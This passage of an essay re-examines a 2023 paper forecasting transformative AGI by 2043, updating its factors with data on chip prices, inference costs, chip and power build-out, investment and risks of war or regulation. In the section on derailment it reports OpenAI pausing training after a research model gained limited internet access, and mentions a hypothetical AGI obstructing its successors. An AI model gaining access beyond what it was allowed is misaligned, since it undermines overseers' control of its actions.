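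Newer chips are faster but cost more to rent. In September 2026, a B200, from the generation after the H100, rented for $6.75 an hour and an H100 for $3.28, according to Jeong (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24. Nvidia's specifications give the B200 about 2.3 times the H100's speed in standard 16-bit arithmetic, so a dollar bought only about 10% more 16-bit computation on the B200. The B200 has a larger advantage in the less precise 4-bit arithmetic that many AI models can now use.

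Comparing two chips on the same day understates progress, though, because owners of the older chip have to cut its price to compete. The H100's own rental price over time is a better test. If buyers had got 27% more computing per dollar each year, the price would have fallen from $4.76 in May 2023 to about $2.10 by October 2026. The advertised median of $3.53 implies an improvement of about 9% a year. The $2.74 in completed deals implies about 18%, but this overstates the improvement because it compares a negotiated price with a list price. Scarcity explains much of the shortfall, and the cost of making the chips may have fallen faster than their rent. Still, the hardware evidence doesn't justify raising the 16%.

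### The price of a fixed ability

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster. Companies sell access to language models by the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Epoch AI took leading models' scores on six benchmarks and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each score. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% at $0.12 per million tokens, about 1/300 of the price. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on those questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores it tracked, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

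The price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens a model uses. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead compared the cost of running whole benchmarks, and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They attributed about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Costs may fall more slowly for harder problems. In an earlier study they cite, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on a standard set of maths problems, but only 3.2-fold on problems from a difficult competition.

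Newer models can also get the same result with fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which summarises a later Epoch AI analysis, reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to get about 27% of a set of university-level maths problems right. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million.

If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, the paper's gap of five orders of magnitude would close in five to seven years. An AGI that cost $2.5 million an hour in 2035 could then cost $25 an hour by about 2042. At the threefold rate for algorithms alone, closing the gap would take more than ten years. However, nobody has seen the price of one ability fall by five orders of magnitude, and the measured falls are for abilities that developers could teach to much smaller models once a large model had them. The abilities needed to run a shop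 or nurse a patient may be harder to fit into small models.

### Cheaper tokens or cheaper labour?

Customers usually use these savings to move to better models and give them longer jobs, rather than to do the same work for less. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices for mid-tier models halve about every 1.55 years. The price of a fixed ability falls much faster, because what counts as mid-tier keeps improving. Reasoning models generate many tokens before they answer, and an agent may reread its files dozens of times. SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that its staff had used billions of tokens in a week, at an average of about $5 per million.

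At that price, $25 buys five million tokens. Whether this is enough to replace an hour of human work depends on the job:

cost per human hour = (tokens per attempt × price per token) ÷ (success rate × hours a person would take)

If the price per token falls by half and the agent uses twice as many, the labour is no cheaper.

The philosopher Toby Ord made one of the first attempts to estimate this cost in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He took a METR chart of how models' time horizons grow with their budgets, and divided each budget by the 50% time horizon it bought. At their most economical, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, against $120 for a human software engineer. Near the limit of their abilities they cost far more. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 reached $350. Ord concluded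 that there was moderate evidence of hourly costs rising exponentially, so the newest abilities might be too expensive to use at first. He also warned that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were only estimates and looked too high.

A later analysis of METR's public data came to the opposite conclusion. The budgets in Ord's chart are limits, and a model allowed to spend $10 on each task usually spends much less. When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks that take a person one to two hours, its median cost was $1.29. Leading models typically cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks at the edge of the models' abilities, and this share had not risen as the models improved. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task they could complete still doubled about every three months.

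This second method better approximates what an employer would pay. It is also biased, because it counts only successful attempts, which tend to be cheaper, but including failures made little difference for most models. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour for an engineer, 3% is $3.60 an hour.

Checking an AI's work can easily cost more than running the AI. Suppose an agent attempts one-hour tasks for $3.60 each and succeeds half the time, and an engineer paid $120 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt. Each attempt then costs $23.60, including $20 for the checking, and each success costs $47.20, of which $7.20 is for the AI. That is much less than the engineer would cost but still well above $25. To meet the paper's standard, AI labour has to become reliable enough that people can mostly stop checking it.

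### What would the factor be now?

The $3.60 also gives a rough measure of how much computing AI needs. Even if the AI company spent the whole fee on chips, it could rent only 1.3 H100s for an hour at October's price of $2.74, or about 1.3e15 FLOPS. So for the software tasks AI can do, the computing needed per hour of human work already falls within the lowest of the paper's ten bands, to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 10% chance.

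That does not settle how much computing an AI would need to do nearly everything, because the work AI still can't do may need the most. A robot has to process video continuously, and an AI that learned on the job might have to keep training as it worked, which takes much more computing than answering questions. But AGI seems more likely to need ten H100s than a billion, since systems that run on one or two can already do skilled work.

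To illustrate how sensitive the factor is, put 50% on 1e16 FLOPS or less, 20% on 1e17 and 10% on 1e18, and leave the paper's hardware forecast alone:

0.98 × 0.50 + 0.48 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.594

However much of the remaining 20% falls on 1e19, it adds less than half a percentage point, so the factor rises from 16% to about 60%. These probabilities are illustrative. A more cautious reader might put 30% on the lowest band, 20% on 1e17 and 15% on 1e18, which gives about 40%. To get back to 16%, a reader would have to believe that the cheapness of today's AI is almost no evidence about the cost of AGI.

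## Are enough chips and power plants being built, and what could still stop the build-out?

Companies are building chip and power capacity for AI much faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected, even though the cheap AGI that was supposed to justify the expense does not exist yet. Their 2023 paper gave a 46% chance that the world would have enough chips and electricity by 2043 for AI to do a tenth of all human work.

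### Where the 46% comes from

The figure in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* is an average across seven levels of need, from under 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips) to over a billion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the world's chance of meeting each level and treated all seven levels as equally likely. Factories would have five years to make the wafers. These would carry the X100, an imaginary chip of about 2038 that does 100 times as much computing as an H100 for the same energy.

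| Wafers needed | Power needed | Chance of getting both |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 1 GW | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 GW | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 GW | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 GW | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 GW | 3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 GW | Under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 10,000 GW | Under 1% |

The power column in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' table doesn't match the rest of their paper, which assumes 50 chips per wafer and 2 kW per chip, including cooling. At those rates, a million wafers would need 100 GW, but the table lists 10 GW. Adjusting the column to match, while keeping their odds for each amount of power, lowers the factor from 46% to about 38%.

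A second inconsistency matters more and works in the other direction. By this stage the cascade already assumes that AI labour costs less than $25 an hour. A tenth of the world's work is about a trillion hours a year, so the whole bill can't exceed $25 trillion. If an X100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the price the paper assumed for an H100, that sum pays for

$25 trillion ÷ ($2.50 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.1 billion chips

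running all year, or about 23 million wafers. The last three rows of the table need at least 100 million. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included them because training might take enormous amounts of computing, but an AI that expensive to train would already have failed the cost test. The first four rows alone, with the power figures corrected, average about 67%. That is a better reading of the paper's own assumptions than 46%, and it uses no evidence from after 2023.

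### Chips

In early 2023 Nvidia's data-centre business was selling about $16 billion of hardware a year. Sales had been growing by about 50% a year, a rate Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called "blistering". At that pace, sales would have reached roughly $70 billion a year by late 2026. Nvidia instead reported $107.6 billion for the quarter ending on 25 October 2026, a yearly rate of $430 billion. At 50% annual growth, sales would not have reached that level until 2031.

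The actual growth rate of Nvidia's data-centre sales is about 140% a year. That rate cannot last, because sales would exceed the world's 2023 economic output by early 2033.

Revenue also overstates the growth in manufacturing, since Nvidia now earns far more from each wafer. *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), from the trade blog Borecraft, gives a projection that wafer shipments for AI processors will rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 80% a year. The paper's 10-million-wafer row requires growth of only 36% a year, but for 15 years.

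Part of this growth came from taking factory space away from phones and laptops. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is devoting just under 60% of its 3-nanometre output to AI in 2026 and will devote 86% in 2027, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. TSMC could start 180,000 of these wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). At that rate, an 86% share would be nearly 1.9 million wafers a year, so in 2027 the industry may come close to the 2 million a year that the 10-million-wafer row requires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the industry had only an even chance of reaching that level in time.

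After that, there will be little left to take from phones, and growth will depend on new factories. The total supply of leading-edge wafers has grown more slowly, by about 24% a year. The paper put it at about 2 million in 2022, and quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* add up to about 3.8 million for 2025.

The slowest part of the supply chain may be the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected it to build about 60 in 2023. ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at around 65, with plans for 30% more in 2027. Even that will not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' warning that the production of chipmaking equipment cannot be rushed has held up well.

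The number of lithography machines required is plausible. In 2022, about 150 machines existed and the world made 2 million leading-edge wafers, or about 13,000 per machine. At that rate, making 23 million wafers over five years would take about 350 machines. ASML would take four years to build that many at its planned 2027 rate. Makers of AI chips would have to compete for the machines with makers of memory and other chips.

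Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that, on 2023 hardware, AIs needing 1e16 FLOPS each would take about 2 billion H100s to do a tenth of human work. The world had the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, or 1% of that number, on 31 March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026). Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, estimated that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would reach the equivalent of 2 billion in just under four years. At 50% a year, which the paper called blistering, it would get there in 2037, still within the paper's deadline.

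### Power

Those 2 billion H100s would need about 3,000 GW, six times the average output of all US power stations combined. With the paper's hundredfold gain in energy efficiency by 2038, the same work would need 30 GW. That gain requires efficiency to improve by 36% a year, and AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

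If AGI needs ten times as much computing, however, the power requirement rises to 300 GW, and the requirement in the 10-million-wafer row is 1,000 GW. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw solar as one way to supply this much power. They counted about 150 GW of new panels a year, which produce about 30 GW on average because of night and cloud. The industry group SolarPower Europe counted 597 GW of new panels in 2024, about four times as much. At the 2024 rate, installing enough panels to average 1,000 GW would still take more than eight years, even if AI used all their output.

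Gas is the usual alternative for a data centre that must run all night, but turbines are scarce. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, told investors in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with about 80 GW of orders and reservations, stretching into 2029. Data centres themselves can be built faster. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed about four years for a gas or coal plant and ten for a nuclear one.

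Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also worried that training an AGI might require 10 to 100 GW in one place. The largest site in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle in Indiana, with computing hardware that can draw about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that rate it would reach 10 GW in 2029. But the biggest project Epoch AI tracks, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, will have only about 2.3 GW when it is finished in 2028, so growth will slow unless companies add larger projects soon.

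### A trillion dollars

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that 100 GW of power plants could easily cost $1 trillion, "far beyond any private investment ever made". Private companies now spend nearly that much every year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and the equipment inside them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. No single project costs close to $1 trillion, but Google alone has signed agreements for $924 billion of future purchases.

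The companies can't keep increasing their spending this quickly for many more years out of their own income. By Fitzgerald's count, the four had $62 billion of cash left after investment in the past year, 70% less than a year earlier, and in the third quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in. But they can also borrow, and an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

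Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' other trillion-dollar statement, "No one is going to spend $1T on a model by 2030," looks much safer. The largest training run so far drew somewhat over 100 MW, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which uses Epoch AI's data. At 2 kW each, 50,000 H100s would draw 100 MW, and renting them for six months at October's price of $2.74 an hour each would cost about $600 million. A trillion dollars is roughly 1,700 times as much. Companies are spending most of the new money on computers that serve customers and run experiments, and they divide those computers among many models.

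Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also used spending as one of their market signals. They noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $115 billion in cash in 2023 and was choosing not to spend it on a race to AGI, which suggested that its well-informed managers did not expect to make a fortune that way. Google now plans to invest about $200 billion in a year. Another signal was Anthropic's valuation, then about $4 billion. In February 2026 investors valued the company at $380 billion, which is still only 4% of the $10 trillion that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a serious contender for AGI should be worth.

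Interest rates have moved less. The paper argued that they should be high if people expected explosive growth, but the 30-year real rate, which excludes inflation, was only 1.6% in May 2023. It had risen to around 2.5% by late 2025, though heavy government borrowing could explain that rise as easily as AI could. Investors now appear to expect AI to become a very large industry, but not to do nearly all human work.

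This evidence supports higher odds for the middle of the table. The paper's odds, with the power figures corrected, are 60% for a million wafers and 17% for 10 million. Raising those to 90% and 40%, and leaving out the rows that exceed the $25 budget, gives a factor of about 80%. The 40% is a guess and depends mainly on power.

### Could governments or AI companies stop it?

The five probabilities of avoiding derailment multiply to 38%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if AGI arrived by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years of that period, so a delay of a few years could push it past the deadline.

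Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that regulation would not derail AGI at 70%. Societies have held back nuclear power, human cloning and the editing of human embryos. AGI would give governments more reasons to act, including mass unemployment, national security and the risk of catastrophe.

In autumn 2026 the leading companies began to slow themselves down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in their response that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. A pause by one company in one stage of its work therefore does little to the overall schedule, but the estimate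 is a poor guide to the effect of a long halt enforced on every company.

OpenAI's 11-day pause is the nearest thing so far to a delay caused by AI itself, which the paper gave a 90% chance of avoiding. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind an early AGI that warned people to stop, or that obstructed its successors for reasons of its own. In OpenAI's case, people decided to pause because of what the model had done, not because it asked them to.

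Governments have become more active, but mostly in ways that would not stop development. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks.

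Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Such talks affect two of the paper's factors, since better relations make a war less likely but also make it easier for the two countries to agree on a slowdown, which neither would accept alone.

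Residents and local officials blocked or delayed $98 billion of American data-centre projects in the second quarter of 2025, according to the research group Data Center Watch. Developers can often move a project elsewhere, so the opposition reduces total construction by much less than that. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate of a 70% chance that regulation won't derail AGI remains plausible, because the kind of law they worried about would come only when AGI was close.

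### War, pandemics and depressions

The 70% for war comes from a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would push AGI past the deadline:

1 − 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.70

Most of the risk was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. TSMC made all the most advanced AI chips, and its chairman had said that nobody could take over its factories by force, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected many forecasts of a conflict, and several have now expired:

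| Forecast | Date made | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict between China and Taiwan by 2023 (Insight Prediction) | Nov 2022 | 6% | Did not happen |
| China invades by 2025 (Metaculus) | May 2023 | 5% | Did not happen |
| China blockades Taiwan by 2025 (Metaculus) | May 2023 | 11% | Did not happen |
| Conflict with over 100 deaths within five years (six superforecasters) | July 2021 | 14% | Did not happen |
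| China invades by 2030 (Metaculus) | May 2023 | 29% | Open |
| China invades by 2035 (Metaculus) | May 2023 | 40% | Open |

These results are weak evidence that the forecasters were too pessimistic, because events with a 5% to 14% chance usually don't happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied most on superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters' 14% over five years is about 3% a year, or 38% over the 16 years that remain. So the years without such an event since 2021 have hardly reduced the risk before the deadline.

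In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, American intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, the year by which Xi had told the army to be ready. TSMC is also expanding abroad. *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus, 2026) quotes an analyst who expects it to add 3-nanometre capacity in Arizona and possibly Japan, as well as in Taiwan. But new factories abroad take years to build, and a war in the next few years would still cut off most of the supply. The 70% estimate may prove somewhat pessimistic if chip production becomes much less concentrated in Taiwan, but it is not obviously wrong.

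Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 90% chance of avoiding a delay from pandemics, based on a 95% chance each for natural and engineered ones. They started from a yearly risk of about 1% for an outbreak as deadly as the 1918 flu. At that rate, there is about a 97% chance of going three and a half years without such an outbreak, so the lack of one is almost no evidence for or against their estimate.

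Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed a 0.5% annual risk of a depression, or about 10% over 20 years, and guessed that half of all depressions would delay AGI, which gives a 95% chance of avoiding such a delay. The greater danger now may be a crash in AI investment. Spending on computing infrastructure had reached 1.4% of US GDP by early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. If customers pay less than investors expect, companies could cancel factories and power stations while the rest of the economy stays healthy, a case the paper's depression estimate doesn't cover.

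All five numbers depend on how soon AGI might come. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised readers who expected it within 5 or 10 years to reduce the derailment risks substantially, because there would be less time for anything to go wrong. As a rough guide, if the paper's combined risk were spread evenly over 20 years, the chance of avoiding derailment would be

0.38^(T/20)

over T years. That is 61% for ten years and 78% for five. An early arrival also leaves room for delay: a war that held AGI back from 2034 to 2040 would be a disaster, but it would not make the forecast of AGI by 2043 wrong. Regulation fits this formula worst, because the pressure for it will probably grow as AGI gets closer, however soon that is.
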